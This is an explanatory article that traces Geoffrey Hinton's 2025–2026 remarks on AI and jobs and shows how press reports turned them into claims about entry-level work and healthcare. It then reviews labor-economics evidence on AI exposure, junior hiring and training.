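# Geoffrey Hinton's January 2026 claims about entry-level jobs and healthcare

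## What Hinton said, and when

Geoffrey Hinton is a British computer scientist and a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto. He did much of the early work on neural networks, the programs behind today's AI. They learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. He shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, in 2018 and the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. Since leaving Google in 2023, he has warned the public about what AI might do, including to jobs.

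In January 2026, news reports said Hinton had predicted that AI would cause mass unemployment, that it would hit entry-level and routine jobs hardest, and that healthcare would be the only fairly safe sector. In 2025 he had already predicted mass unemployment, and in June of that year he had said that AI would take over "mundane intellectual labor". The emphasis on entry-level jobs and the idea that only healthcare would be fairly safe came mostly from reporters.

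### The podcast of June 2025

The healthcare claim goes back to one answer in *Godfather of AI*, an episode of Steven Bartlett's podcast The Diary Of A CEO released on 16 June 2025. In Singju Post's transcript, Hinton first concedes that earlier technologies created new jobs. Cash machines, for instance, left many bank tellers employed and doing more interesting work. He thinks AI is more like the machines of the Industrial Revolution, after which nobody could make a living digging ditches. "For mundane intellectual labor, AI is just going to replace everybody," he said, though he added that in practice one person with an AI assistant might do the work of ten.

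Hinton's example was his niece, who answers letters of complaint to a health service. A letter used to take her 25 minutes. Now a chatbot drafts the reply and she checks it, which takes five minutes in total, so her employer needs a fifth as many people like her, assuming the number of complaints stays about the same. He said some jobs, "like in healthcare", are more elastic, by which he meant that people would use much more of the work if it became cheaper. If doctors were five times as efficient, he said, everyone could have five times as much care for the same price. He added, "But most jobs, I think, are not like that."

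Hinton used healthcare as an example in this answer, and he had doctors in mind. He said most other kinds of work do not behave in the same way, but did not say how many do. His niece's job, which he expected to shrink, is also in a health service. Later in the conversation, he said he thought plumbing was less at risk because machines are still poor at physical work.

Hinton mentioned young workers only near the end, when Bartlett asked how soon mass displacement would arrive. He thought it was already starting. He had read in the *Atlantic* that university graduates were finding it hard to get jobs, and said "part of that may be" that employers were using AI for the work those graduates would have done. That is the closest he comes in this record to a claim about entry-level workers, and he hedged it twice. He named call-center and paralegal work as being in danger, and people of any age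 and experience do those jobs. He also said that a person would have to be "very skilled" to hold a job AI could not do, which sounds bad for beginners, but he was answering a question about whether AI would create new jobs.

Some coverage stayed close to Hinton's remarks. The Canadian broadcaster CP24 used his own phrase in its headline, *‘Godfather of AI’ says intellectually mundane jobs will disappear* (2025). Burleigh went further in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says this sector will be safe* (2025), published in the American business magazine *Fortune*, writing that Hinton had predicted that "one industry will be safe from the potential jobs armageddon", meaning healthcare. She did not present those words as a quotation, and nothing like them appears in the transcript, although she also quoted his remark that most jobs are different.

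### September to December 2025

In September Hinton's forecast became broader and more political. He told the *Financial Times* that rich people would use AI to replace workers, which would "create massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits", and he blamed the capitalist system rather than the technology. Ma (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*, quotes the interview at length, including Hinton's remark that nobody knows what will happen and that people who claim to know are "just being silly".

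In a Bloomberg TV interview on 31 October, Hinton said he thought the big companies were betting on "massive job replacement", and he doubted that AI would create jobs as earlier technologies had (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*). He also expected AI to do "tremendous good" in healthcare, but that remark was about patients and did not address what would happen to staff.

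Fore (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says Bill Gates and Elon Musk are right*, reports on Hinton's November discussion with Senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University. Hinton said massive unemployment "seems very likely to a large number of people". This was oddly indirect, since he had told Bartlett in June that huge job displacement was "definitely more probable than not". He now accepted that AI would create some jobs, but far fewer than it would eliminate. He also compared forecasting AI to driving in fog, since one can see a year or two ahead quite well but can't see ten years ahead at all.

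The last interview of the year, broadcast on 28 December, has a full transcript (CNN's *State of the Union*, 2025). When the host, Jake Tapper, asked what 2026 would bring, Hinton said he expected AI to get better and to have "the capabilities to replace many, many jobs". He said it could already replace people in call centers. His other example was software. He said the length of task that AI can complete doubles about every seven months, and had gone from a minute's worth of coding to projects of about an hour. In a few years, he said, AI would be able to do projects that take months, and software engineering would then need very few people. (At that pace, going from one hour to a working month of 170 hours would take between seven and eight doublings, or a little over four years.) His forecast for 2026 was about what AI would be able to do. He did not say how many jobs employers would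 cut that year, and about healthcare he said only that AI would make it much better.

Journalists' versions of the CNN interview drifted away from it within days:

- Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*, turned the coding example into one about speed, with AI doing in minutes what used to take an hour. Hinton had been talking about how long a project AI can finish at all.
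- Alleyne (2025), in *A Stark Warning*, opened with the quotation "Human intelligence is becoming irrelevant" and had Hinton predicting that millions of jobs could disappear by 2026. He had actually said that AI was going to make intelligence "more or less irrelevant", and the millions of jobs came from Tapper's introduction.
- The security news site Red Hot Cyber, in Red Hot Cyber's *AI Job Losses* (2026), had him warning on 2 January about "routine professions", a phrase that he did not use on the program.

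### What appeared in January 2026

*Fortune* published the article that joins all the claims together on 12 January 2026. Its author, Ma, states in a closing note that an earlier version ran on 6 September 2025, and he dates the main quotations in the text, so a careful reader could see how old they were. Taken apart, the article looks like this:

| Claim in the January article | Whose words | Where they come from |
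|---|---|---|
| AI will create massive unemployment | Hinton's | *Financial Times*, September 2025 |
| AI is shrinking opportunities, above all at the entry level | Ma's | Also in his *Fortune* articles of 1 November and 28 December 2025 |
| Healthcare is "the one industry that will be safe" | Ma's, close to Burleigh's | *Fortune*, 17 June 2025 |
| More efficient doctors would mean more care | Hinton's | Podcast, June 2025 |
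| AI will take over mundane tasks and spare some highly skilled jobs | Ma's paraphrase of Hinton | Podcast, June 2025 |

Ma offers the sentence about entry-level work as background on the labor market, not as Hinton's view. It comes right after the *Financial Times* quotations, so a hurried reader could easily attribute it to Hinton.

The healthcare quotation has a smaller discrepancy. *Fortune* quotes Hinton as saying that patients always want more care "if there's no cost to it". Singju Post has two sentences, the second of which states flatly that there is no cost. *Fortune*'s version makes better sense as speech. It is also a weaker claim, because it makes the endless demand for care depend on patients not having to pay.

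Hinton did give a new interview that month, to the BBC program *Newsnight*. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a detailed summary dated 20 January, reports him saying that companies have to replace jobs to earn back what they are spending on AI, and that they have not thought through what happens if a very large number of workers lose their jobs. He also conceded that his 2016 forecast about AI reading medical scans was off by a factor of two or three. The summary mentions neither entry-level jobs nor healthcare as a safe place to work. It is weaker evidence than the CNN transcript because a summary can leave things out, but it would probably have included either claim if he had made it.

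IBTimes UK's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Says These Entry-Level Jobs Will Be First*, published a little later, attributes the entry-level claim to Hinton most plainly. The article draws on the CNN interview and the podcast, and adds that many graduates start in call-center and support roles. It then reports that Hinton attributes graduates' difficulties "directly" to companies replacing junior staff with software. Hinton had used the more tentative words "part of that may be". Neither this article nor *Fortune*'s quotes Hinton himself naming entry-level jobs, in January 2026 or before.

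### Why he expects replacement on a large scale

Hinton's main reason is financial. By his estimate, technology companies were putting roughly a trillion dollars into data centers and chips by late 2025, and four of them (Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon) were expected to spend $420 billion in the next fiscal year, according to Ma's report on the Bloomberg interview. Hinton argues that chatbot subscriptions cannot bring in that much, but selling employers AI that does their workers' jobs for less money could, so the companies must be counting on it. When Bloomberg's interviewer asked whether the investment could pay off without destroying jobs, he replied, "I believe that it can't." If he is right, AI will have replaced a great many workers if the investment pays off, but the investors may lose their bet. The argument also doesn't account for employers who buy AI so that the same staff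 can produce more. Hinton would presumably answer, as he did on the podcast, that in most jobs nobody wants five times the output, but then his argument about investment depends on a second one about demand. On *Newsnight*, according to Stellar Moments, he also raised a problem with the companies' bet, which is that people without wages stop buying things.

### February to November 2026

The press kept reporting Hinton's old remarks as news. On 16 August 2026, *Fortune* reran the Georgetown story as *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2026), with a note giving the original date of 4 December 2025. Just after midnight, the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, in *«عراب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يحذر* (البيان, 2026), described a *Fortune* report on Hinton and mass unemployment as new warnings.

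Hinton spoke about jobs again on 6 October, on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*. The Chinese business site Huxiu published a long account of the conversation, *AI教父”辛顿最新警告：人类可能只剩一两年准备时间* (虎嗅网, 2026). According to this account, the host asked which work AI was least likely to replace. Hinton again suggested plumbing, as reasonably safe for about ten years, and did not rank safe occupations. He also doubted that empathy is a lasting human advantage, because in some medical tests people found an AI doctor's answers more patient and empathetic than a human doctor's. That doubt is hard to reconcile with the view that healthcare is the only safe field. The account then describes junior programmers, young analysts and new editors losing the tasks they used to learn from, but this passage does not quote Hinton and reads as the writer's own commentary.

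Ten days later, Hinton was answering an attack on his predictions by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Critics could also use an old forecast against him, the one mentioned in the title of Jones (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*. His latest remark on jobs comes third-hand. *辛顿说失业是AI巨头赚钱的副作用，这是真的吗？* (新浪财经, 2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina Finance that carries a notice that AI generated the text, cites a report of 25 November by the technology site InfoQ. In that report, Hinton reportedly said that mass unemployment is an unintended result of AI company heads' pursuit of large profits. This fits what he told the *Financial Times* a year earlier, though the source is too weak to rely on by itself.

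### The claims as propositions

Taken together, Hinton's statements and the reporters' additions amount to five claims that labor-market data could support or count against.

1. **Routine work goes first.** This is close to Hinton's own view, if "mundane intellectual labor" means desk work that follows rules someone could write down. Employment should then fall earlier and further in occupations made up of such work than in others.
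2. **Juniors lose most.** Hinton offered this as a possible part of the explanation for graduates' troubles, and reporters made it a prediction. The comparison to look for is between people in their first jobs and experienced people in the same occupation.
3. **Mass unemployment follows.** Hinton has said this repeatedly since September 2025, without a figure or a date, which makes it hard to refute. A sustained rise in unemployment, starting among people whose work AI can do, would support it.
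4. **Healthcare is protected.** Hinton argued this for doctors, and *Fortune* extended it to an industry. Steady employment in hospitals counts for the claim only where AI has actually made the staff more efficient.
5. **Only healthcare is protected.** This one belongs to the reporters. A single other sector whose jobs hold up for similar reasons would refute it, and Hinton's own advice about plumbing already points to one.

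Some of these claims could be true and others false. A paralegal with thirty years' experience may do routine work, while the work of a first-year doctor is often not routine. Juniors can also lose jobs without unemployment rising much, because official statistics generally count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work.

Statisticians sort adults into three groups. The *employed* did some paid work in the week of the survey, even a few hours, or were temporarily absent from a job. The *unemployed* have no job, are available for work and have recently looked for it. Everybody else is *outside the labor force*, such as full-time students who are not seeking work, retired people, parents at home and people who have given up looking. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed divided by the employed and unemployed together, so it excludes people outside the labor force.

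If 600 of 1,000 young people have jobs, 40 are looking for work and 360 are doing neither, the unemployment rate is 40 out of 640, or 6.3%. If employers hire 30 fewer of them and those 30 keep looking for work, the rate rises to 70 out of 640, or 10.9%. If those 30 stay at university instead and don't look for work, the rate is 40 out of 610, or 6.6%, and hardly anyone would notice the change. In both cases, 570 have jobs instead of 600.

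## Routine, entry-level and AI-exposed work

The press reports of January 2026 mentioned "entry-level" and "routine" jobs together, as if they were roughly the same. Most of the studies that could test Hinton's claims instead measure what economists call AI exposure. The three categories overlap, but a worker can belong to any one of them alone.

Routine work consists of tasks that a machine can do "by following explicit rules", a definition that goes back to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). In that paper, Autor, Levy and Murnane argued that computers replace people in these tasks and help people with problem-solving and complex communication. Routine tasks can be cognitive, like checking invoices against orders, or manual, like packing boxes on a production line. A night guard's job may be very dull, but it isn't routine in this sense, because nobody could write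 down what to do about every noise.

"Entry-level" describes a worker in their first job in an occupation. Studies use age as a stand-in, usually 22 to 25 or 20 to 24, so they miss a 40-year-old who has just retrained as a programmer and include a 24-year-old who has done data entry since leaving school at 18.

An AI exposure score measures how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. It does not forecast job loss. Trainees and experienced workers with the same job title get the same score.

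Four invented workers show how different these groups can be. Their AI-exposure scores run from 0 to 1 and come from *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026), which lists the most widely used ratings, made in 2023, for hundreds of American occupations.

| Worker | Routine work? | Entry-level? | Exposure score of the occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-entry clerk, aged 55 | Yes | No | 0.833 |
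| Trainee electrician, aged 20 | Partly | Yes | 0.143 (electricians' helpers: 0.042) |
| Junior programmer, aged 23 | Partly | Yes | 0.941 |
| Senior financial analyst, aged 45 | Mostly not | No | 0.462 |

A data-entry clerk with decades of experience is a good example of someone doing what Hinton calls "mundane intellectual labor." If AI takes her job, that supports his claim about routine work but not his claim about entry-level jobs. A trainee electrician has an entry-level job, but AI can do very little of the work.

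The programmer is harder to classify. Some of a junior programmer's work follows rules, such as converting dates between formats, but finding out why a program crashes only on Mondays does not. Junior and senior programmers both score 0.941, so the score can't show whether juniors are at greater risk. The analyst's score of 0.462 is above the average for all occupations (0.34) but well below the scores of most computer jobs. A newer measure puts financial analysts among the most exposed workers, so whether the analyst counts as exposed depends on which measure a study uses.

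### How the 2023 scores work

The ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a paper written mostly at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They used O\*NET, a US government database that divides about a thousand occupations into 19,265 tasks. For each task, they asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a worker needs without making the result worse. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if someone would first have to build extra software around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks.

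Hinton's niece answers letters of complaint, a task that would score 1 because a chatbot cut the time she spends on it by far more than half. The closest occupation in the database is probably correspondence clerk, which has one of the highest scores, 0.952.

Suppose a rental office employs an assistant with four tasks. The last two columns of the table matter only for the newer measure.

| Task | 2023 rating | Share of working time | Use of AI for this task |
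|---|---|---|---|
| Answering tenants' emails | 1 | 30% | Common; people edit the drafts |
| Writing apartment listings | 1 | 10% | Common; AI does the whole task |
| Matching rent payments to accounts | 0.5 | 20% | Too rare to count |
| Showing apartments to visitors | 0 | 40% | None |

The assistant's exposure score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4, or 0.625. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately made no distinction between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one, so the score doesn't mean that AI will do 62.5% of the job or that the office will employ 62.5% fewer assistants.

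The 0.5 is a convention too. Eloundou and colleagues also calculated a lower bound, which gives no credit to tasks that need extra software, and an upper bound, which gives them full credit. These bounds are 0.5 and 0.75 for the rental assistant, but much further apart across all occupations. Based on ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4, the average across occupations is 0.14 at the lower bound, 0.34 with half credit and 0.55 at the upper bound.

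Human raters also judged the tasks. On this three-step scale, they agreed with GPT-4 only about two-thirds of the time, although the two sets of ratings were much closer when averaged over occupations. Eloundou and colleagues concede that the human raters knew language models well but mostly hadn't done the jobs whose tasks they rated. They also doubt whether a list of tasks can describe a job completely, since some of what a competent worker does may not be on any list.

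The most obvious problem with the ratings, which researchers were still using in 2026, is now their age. The raters assumed a model that could take in at most 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing about recent events. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), the ratings' age compounds their other limitations, since they apply an early-2023 model to an American list of occupations, one separate task at a time.

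### What people actually use AI for

Workers may not use AI for a task even where it could help. *Labor market impacts of AI*, by Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gives the example of authorizing drug refills. The task has a full exposure rating of 1, which they think is correct, but they had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Their own measure, observed exposure, counts only tasks that people use Claude for at work.

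To count, a task needs a 2023 rating of at least 0.5 and enough work-related use. The minimum is 100 appearances in Anthropic's data, or about 0.0025% of the traffic, according to Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*. The data come from August and November 2025 and include both conversations with Claude and requests that companies' own software sends to it. Each task that counts then gets a weight. Automating use, where Claude does the task in the worker's place, has a weight of 1, and complementary use, where it helps the worker, has a weight of 0.5. A mixture falls in between. The occupation's score is the average of these weights over all its tasks, with more influence for tasks that take up more of the working day. (Claude estimated how long the tasks take.)

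For the rental assistant, the emails contribute 0.30 × 0.5 and the listings 0.10 × 1. The other tasks contribute nothing, so observed exposure is 0.25, compared with 0.625 on the older score. Part of the difference comes from weighting tasks by time rather than from usage. Showing apartments takes 40% of the assistant's day but is only one of four tasks, so weighting the 2023 ratings by time would by itself lower the older score to 0.5.

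Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, and data-entry keyers are at 67%. Customer service representatives fall between them at 70.1%, according to the technology news site The Decoder's report on the ranking. Their high exposure fits Hinton's remarks about call centers.

For computer and mathematical occupations, Massenkoff and McCrory put observed exposure at 33%, while AI could in theory speed up 94% of the work. The 94% probably counts tasks that need extra software in full. Frank and colleagues' table, which counts those tasks at half, gives an average of 0.741, though it also weights the occupations differently. Either way, much of the work that AI could speed up did not appear in Claude's data.

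The two measures use different scales, however, and observed exposure can be the higher of the two. Customer service representatives score only 0.567 on the 2023 ratings, but a task rated 0.5 can count in full toward observed exposure once companies automate it, and Anthropic was seeing a growing amount of customer service work come through companies' software.

Massenkoff and McCrory also report that 30% of workers have an observed exposure of zero, among them cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards and bartenders. Zero means that none of their tasks reached the minimum in the data, which doesn't prove that AI is useless to them.

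The measure has some outside support. Job growth projected by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, and Massenkoff and McCrory found no such relationship using the 2023 ratings alone. But the effect is small, and the Bureau's figures are only forecasts.

The measure's main weakness is that it covers only one company's product. A lawyer who uses specialized legal software, or an office that has bought a different chatbot, does not appear in Claude's data. The think tank Brookings points out that several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current usage, and that researchers have not agreed on which measure to use. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven measures, including one that starts from human abilities instead of tasks.

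Observed exposure also depends on ratings from 2023. A task that the raters scored 0 cannot count, however often people now use Claude for it. Such tasks made up only about 3% of the usage that Massenkoff and McCrory examined, so the measure left out little usage in 2025. That share should grow as AI becomes able to do tasks that the raters had ruled out.

Frequent use also does not prove that AI does the work well. In January 2026, Anthropic published a version of the calculation that accounts for Claude's success rate, and found that Claude could still do large parts of a data-entry keyer's job. In a survey that Anthropic (2026) launched in April, respondents reported that AI could do a larger share of their work than their occupation's observed exposure implied.

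### Who the exposed workers are

Massenkoff and McCrory found that the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI earned 47% more on average than the 30% with none. Their data came from a government survey from just before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Among the exposed workers, 17.4% had a graduate degree, against 4.5% of the unexposed. The exposed workers were also more likely to be women, by 16 percentage points, and tended to be older, so exposed jobs are not typically beginners' jobs.

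This comparison slightly overstates the exposed group's standing, because almost any group of office workers would look well paid next to cooks and dishwashers. Across all occupations, Frank and colleagues found only a moderate correlation of 0.42 between the 2023 scores and the logarithm of average pay, and the most exposed occupations were in the middle of the pay scale. Customer service, near the top of the observed ranking, usually requires no more than a high school diploma.

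Exposure follows a similar pattern across levels of job preparation. O\*NET sorts occupations into five levels by how much education, experience and training they require. In the 2023 human ratings, average exposure rises from 0.06 at the first level, which includes dishwashers, to 0.47 at the fourth, where a bachelor's degree is normal. It then falls slightly to 0.43 at the fifth, which includes lawyers and pharmacists. Jobs that people enter through an apprenticeship average 0.04.

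Eloundou and colleagues compared their exposure ratings with older scores for routine work. With pay and several other measures held constant, occupations that were one standard deviation higher in routine cognitive work had exposure scores about 0.07 higher by GPT-4's ratings. The same increase in routine manual work went with scores about 0.11 lower. Packaging-machine operators and meat packers scored zero. Jobs that call for writing or programming had high scores, though much of that work is not routine in Autor and colleagues' sense.

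Hinton's own phrase, "mundane intellectual labor", is fairly consistent with this because it specifies intellectual work. Reporters who shortened it to mundane tasks or routine professions left out "intellectual", the most important word. Even the full phrase describes only some of the exposed jobs, since novelists and software developers both score above 0.85.

### Scores for the AI of 2026

Mouchel and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published new ratings in November 2026. They kept the test of whether AI could halve the time a task takes, but assumed a much more capable AI that can plan, browse the web and work in ordinary office software through the worker's own accounts. They had seven freely available AI models rate 18,796 combinations of task and occupation. They gave each model recent news and research about the task, then had it break the task into steps and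 base its rating on the steps that take most of the time.

The figures for some occupations changed a lot. Paralegals, another of Hinton's examples, rose from 0.53 to 0.86, and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. These figures come from a version that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted to match Claude usage more closely. They also published an unadjusted version, which they recommend for studying what AI can do rather than who has adopted it.

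Average exposure fell from 0.345 to 0.297 in the unadjusted version, even though AI had improved greatly since 2023. Six of the seven models marked more tasks than GPT-4 had as ones that AI could speed up by itself. But GPT-4 had also marked 41.4% of tasks as ones that AI could speed up with additional software or the ability to interpret images, and the new models put only 12% to 24% in that group. The fall therefore reflects stricter judgments about software that does not exist yet. When the models rated the tasks without the background material and step-by-step instructions, average exposure was 0.465, well above the 2023 level.

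The number of Americans counted as exposed depends heavily on how much weight these tasks get. The table shows the number of workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Credit for tasks that need more than the AI alone | 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings, unadjusted | 2026 ratings, adjusted to Claude usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half (the usual choice) | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
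| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Which row is right depends on what the score is for, so no experiment could settle it. Someone choosing a degree should probably count software that nobody has built, but someone planning for the next few months might not. The new ratings may still be too low, because fairly small models rated what much larger ones can do, and the news they were given covered office work far better than physical work.

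The ranking of occupations varies less than these totals. With half credit or more, the adjusted 2026 scores rank occupations in nearly the same order as the 2023 ratings (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be identical). Massenkoff and McCrory likewise found that other reasonable ways of building their observed exposure measure hardly changed its ranking. This matters because most of the employment studies compare workers in the most exposed occupations with workers in the least exposed. That comparison requires the ranking to be roughly right, but it doesn't require knowing whether 14 million or 49 million Americans are exposed.

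## Why AI might replace junior workers before senior ones

Hinton never explained why AI should hit beginners harder than their older colleagues. Economists have tried to, and their argument has five premises:

1. Junior workers do the tasks that are easiest to write down and to check.
2. AI can now do those tasks.
3. A firm that uses AI therefore needs fewer people for the same output.
4. The firm shrinks by not hiring, and keeps the people it already has.
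5. Senior workers have judgment that AI lacks.

If the fourth premise is true, beginners could suffer even if the first and last are false. When a firm stops hiring, for any reason, the people who don't work there yet lose out.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

Codified knowledge, such as the steps for reconciling a bank statement, can be learned from texts. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, and people who have it often can't put it into words. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) gives an example from investment banking. Filling in financial models and checking documents before a deal are largely standard procedures, but advising the client requires choosing the right model and noticing oddities that the standard checks miss. New graduates have learned a lot from books but have had little practice. Language models also learn mostly from text,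 so they would plausibly catch up with new graduates before senior workers.

The first premise, though, combines being routine with being easy to check. Older software could only do tasks whose rules a programmer could write down. Ease of checking matters more for today's AI, because companies train models partly by letting them try tasks and rewarding success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this has worked well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder where success is vague or slow to appear. Nobody can write down in advance how to find a particular bug, but a test can show in seconds whether it is gone. Junior programmers may therefore be at risk even in the non-routine parts of their work.

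The economist Luis Garicano describes a "supervision threshold" in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. AI can do tasks below the threshold with little oversight, such as drafting a standard confidentiality agreement. Tasks above it include recognizing that an unusual deal needs its own wording, or that AI-written code has a subtle security hole. In his account, people whose skills are below the threshold compete with AI, while people above it can use AI to do more. He expects the threshold to keep rising, so senior workers who are above it today may later fall below it.

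### How junior work pays for training

Juniors usually pick up tacit knowledge while doing the simpler work. Ide cites Emanuel and colleagues (2026), who found that younger engineers at a large American company received more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they sat near experienced colleagues.

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms have little reason to pay for training in skills that are useful everywhere, because a competitor can hire the worker away afterwards. Garicano argues that employers recover the expense by paying trainees less than their work is worth. For example, a law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's review of contracts. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses that income and would have to train the lawyer at a loss. Luis Rayo, an economist at Northwestern University, says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an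 Endangered Species?* (2026) that what apprentices offer in exchange for knowledge is vanishing.

Garicano and Rayo (2025) turned this into a mathematical model in *Training in the Age of AI*. In the model, AI takes over the simplest work, which makes beginners less useful, but it can also make fully trained workers more productive, which makes training more worthwhile. The outcome depends on the ratio of what a trained worker produces with AI to what AI produces alone. If that ratio is above e (about 2.718), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI.

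A simplified version of the bargain, without AI, shows where e comes from. In this version, trainees work for free but can leave at any time and earn whatever their skills then produce. The firm has to teach slowly, so that staying until the end is always worth at least as much as leaving. If people discount future income at a rate of r per year, a trainee who is T years from the end can produce at most e^(−rT) times a graduate's output G. T years of free work are therefore worth T × G × e^(−rT) to the firm, which is largest when T = 1/r. With a discount rate of 10%, training lasts ten years, and trainees can already produce 1/e, or 37%, of a graduate's output when they start.

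AI below this starting level doesn't affect the bargain. Once AI exceeds it, the trainee has to start at a higher level and the firm has less to teach. If AI alone produces two-thirds as much as a graduate, training in this simplified version shrinks from ten years to about four. Below the threshold, training may still be profitable, but Garicano and Rayo find that further advances in AI could make it collapse.

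Ide's model implies that automation could make training worse even while entry-level employment looks healthy. In a later version of the paper, each expert needs a certain number of beginners, every beginner finds work, and beginners acquire the skill of the expert they work for. Suppose there are as many beginners as experts and each expert needs four beginners. Only the best quarter of experts can then find enough trainees to operate, so the whole next generation learns from that quarter. If machines take over half of the beginners' work, each expert needs only two, and the best half of experts can operate. Every beginner still has a job, but the average mentor is less skilled, so skills improve more slowly from one generation to the next. If each expert needed only one beginner, the next generation would have the same skills as this one, and growth would stop.

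In the 2025 version, Ide estimated the possible damage. Automating 5% of entry-level tasks would lower long-run growth in US output per person by about 0.05 percentage points a year, and automating 30% would lower it by about 0.35. In the 30% case, output would be 7% higher after ten years but almost 20% lower after a century. Ide says this is not a forecast, and he leaves out new kinds of junior jobs and any help AI gives to innovation.

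Both models start from the assumption that AI takes over junior work, so they aren't evidence that it does. But they explain why a firm might cut junior jobs even if it knew this would leave too few experienced workers later. The firm saves the cost of training now, and it can hope to hire people someone else has trained.

### Wages in jobs that reward experience

If AI replaces book learning and makes experience more valuable, wages should show it. Davis looked for this effect in 205 American occupations in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in February 2026. He used Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates to calculate each occupation's experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers' pay exceeds entry-level pay. The median premium is 40%, with premiums below 10% for fast-food cooks and ticket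 agents and above 100% for lawyers and credit analysts. Davis takes a high premium as a sign that a job depends on tacit knowledge.

Across all 205 occupations, he found no relationship between AI exposure and wage growth since late 2022, but a pattern appeared when he took the premium into account. The table shows how wage growth differed for an occupation whose AI exposure was one standard deviation higher.

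| Experience premium | Difference in wage growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −0.28 |
| Median (40%) | −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero |
| High (90th percentile) | +0.2 |

Davis concludes that AI substitutes for both beginners and experienced workers in jobs that pay little extra for experience, but substitutes for beginners and complements experienced workers in jobs that pay much more for it. This is what we would expect if AI replaced junior workers first, but the differences are small. Wage growth in these occupations averaged about 2.2 percentage points above its pre-pandemic trend, so AI exposure accounts for little of the change in pay.

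Another possible explanation, which Davis does not discuss, is that average pay rises when firms stop hiring beginners, even if nobody gets a raise, because fewer low-paid people are left in the average. Suppose an occupation has 20 beginners earning $50,000 and 80 experienced workers earning $100,000. If half the beginner jobs disappear, average pay rises by 4.9%. If the experienced workers earn only $55,000, it rises by 0.8%. The same loss of junior jobs would raise average pay most where the premium for experience is high, which is roughly what Davis found. His results would then still support the claim that firms hire fewer beginners, but not the claim that AI has made experience more valuable.

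### From faster work to fewer hires

Suppose ten clerks at a health service answer letters of complaint full-time, and a chatbot makes them five times as fast, as happened with Hinton's niece. If the number of letters stays the same, two clerks can now do the work. If the number doubles, perhaps because people find that they get quick replies, the health service needs four clerks. If five times as many letters arrive, it needs all ten.

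The number of clerks needed also depends on their other duties. Suppose letters take up 60% of their week and AI doesn't help with the rest, such as phoning patients and attending meetings. The old workload then takes 0.40 + 0.60/5, or 52%, of the time it used to, so the office needs five or six clerks instead of two. A fivefold gain in speed removes four jobs out of five only if it applies to nearly the whole job.

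A firm that needs fewer people can usually wait for some to leave, which avoids severance pay and keeps the workers who know its customers and systems. Davis, citing his colleague Tyler Atkinson, reports that employment among young workers in AI-exposed jobs fell because they were finding work at a low rate rather than because they were laid off. That fits the fourth premise, although firms also stop hiring when interest rates rise or sales fall.

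Companies have taken different approaches to hiring junior workers. Garicano repeats a *New York Times* columnist's account of an unnamed technology executive whose company had stopped hiring software engineers below a middle grade, which usually takes three to seven years to reach. But IBM said in February 2026 that it would triple its US entry-level hiring that year while AI changed what junior employees do, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in PYMNTS's *Jobs news and trends*.

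### The call-center study

The best evidence against the juniors-first argument comes from customer support, a job that Hinton often uses as an example. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 agents whose company gave them an AI assistant to help with customer conversations. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting for it.

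*An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that support agents with an AI assistant resolved about 14% more problems per hour. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that newer and less skilled agents gained most, while the most skilled and experienced gained little or nothing. Customers were also friendlier, and fewer agents quit. The agents provided technical support to businesses in fairly long and complicated conversations, so the novices were doing more than reading out answers to simple questions.

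The novices probably gained because the assistant passed on the best agents' practices to everyone else. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes the results as consistent with this explanation. The best agents may never have written down how they calm an angry customer or narrow down a fault, but their conversations contain examples that a model can learn from. AI can therefore learn some tacit knowledge, at least where work leaves a detailed written record, and this counts against the fifth premise.

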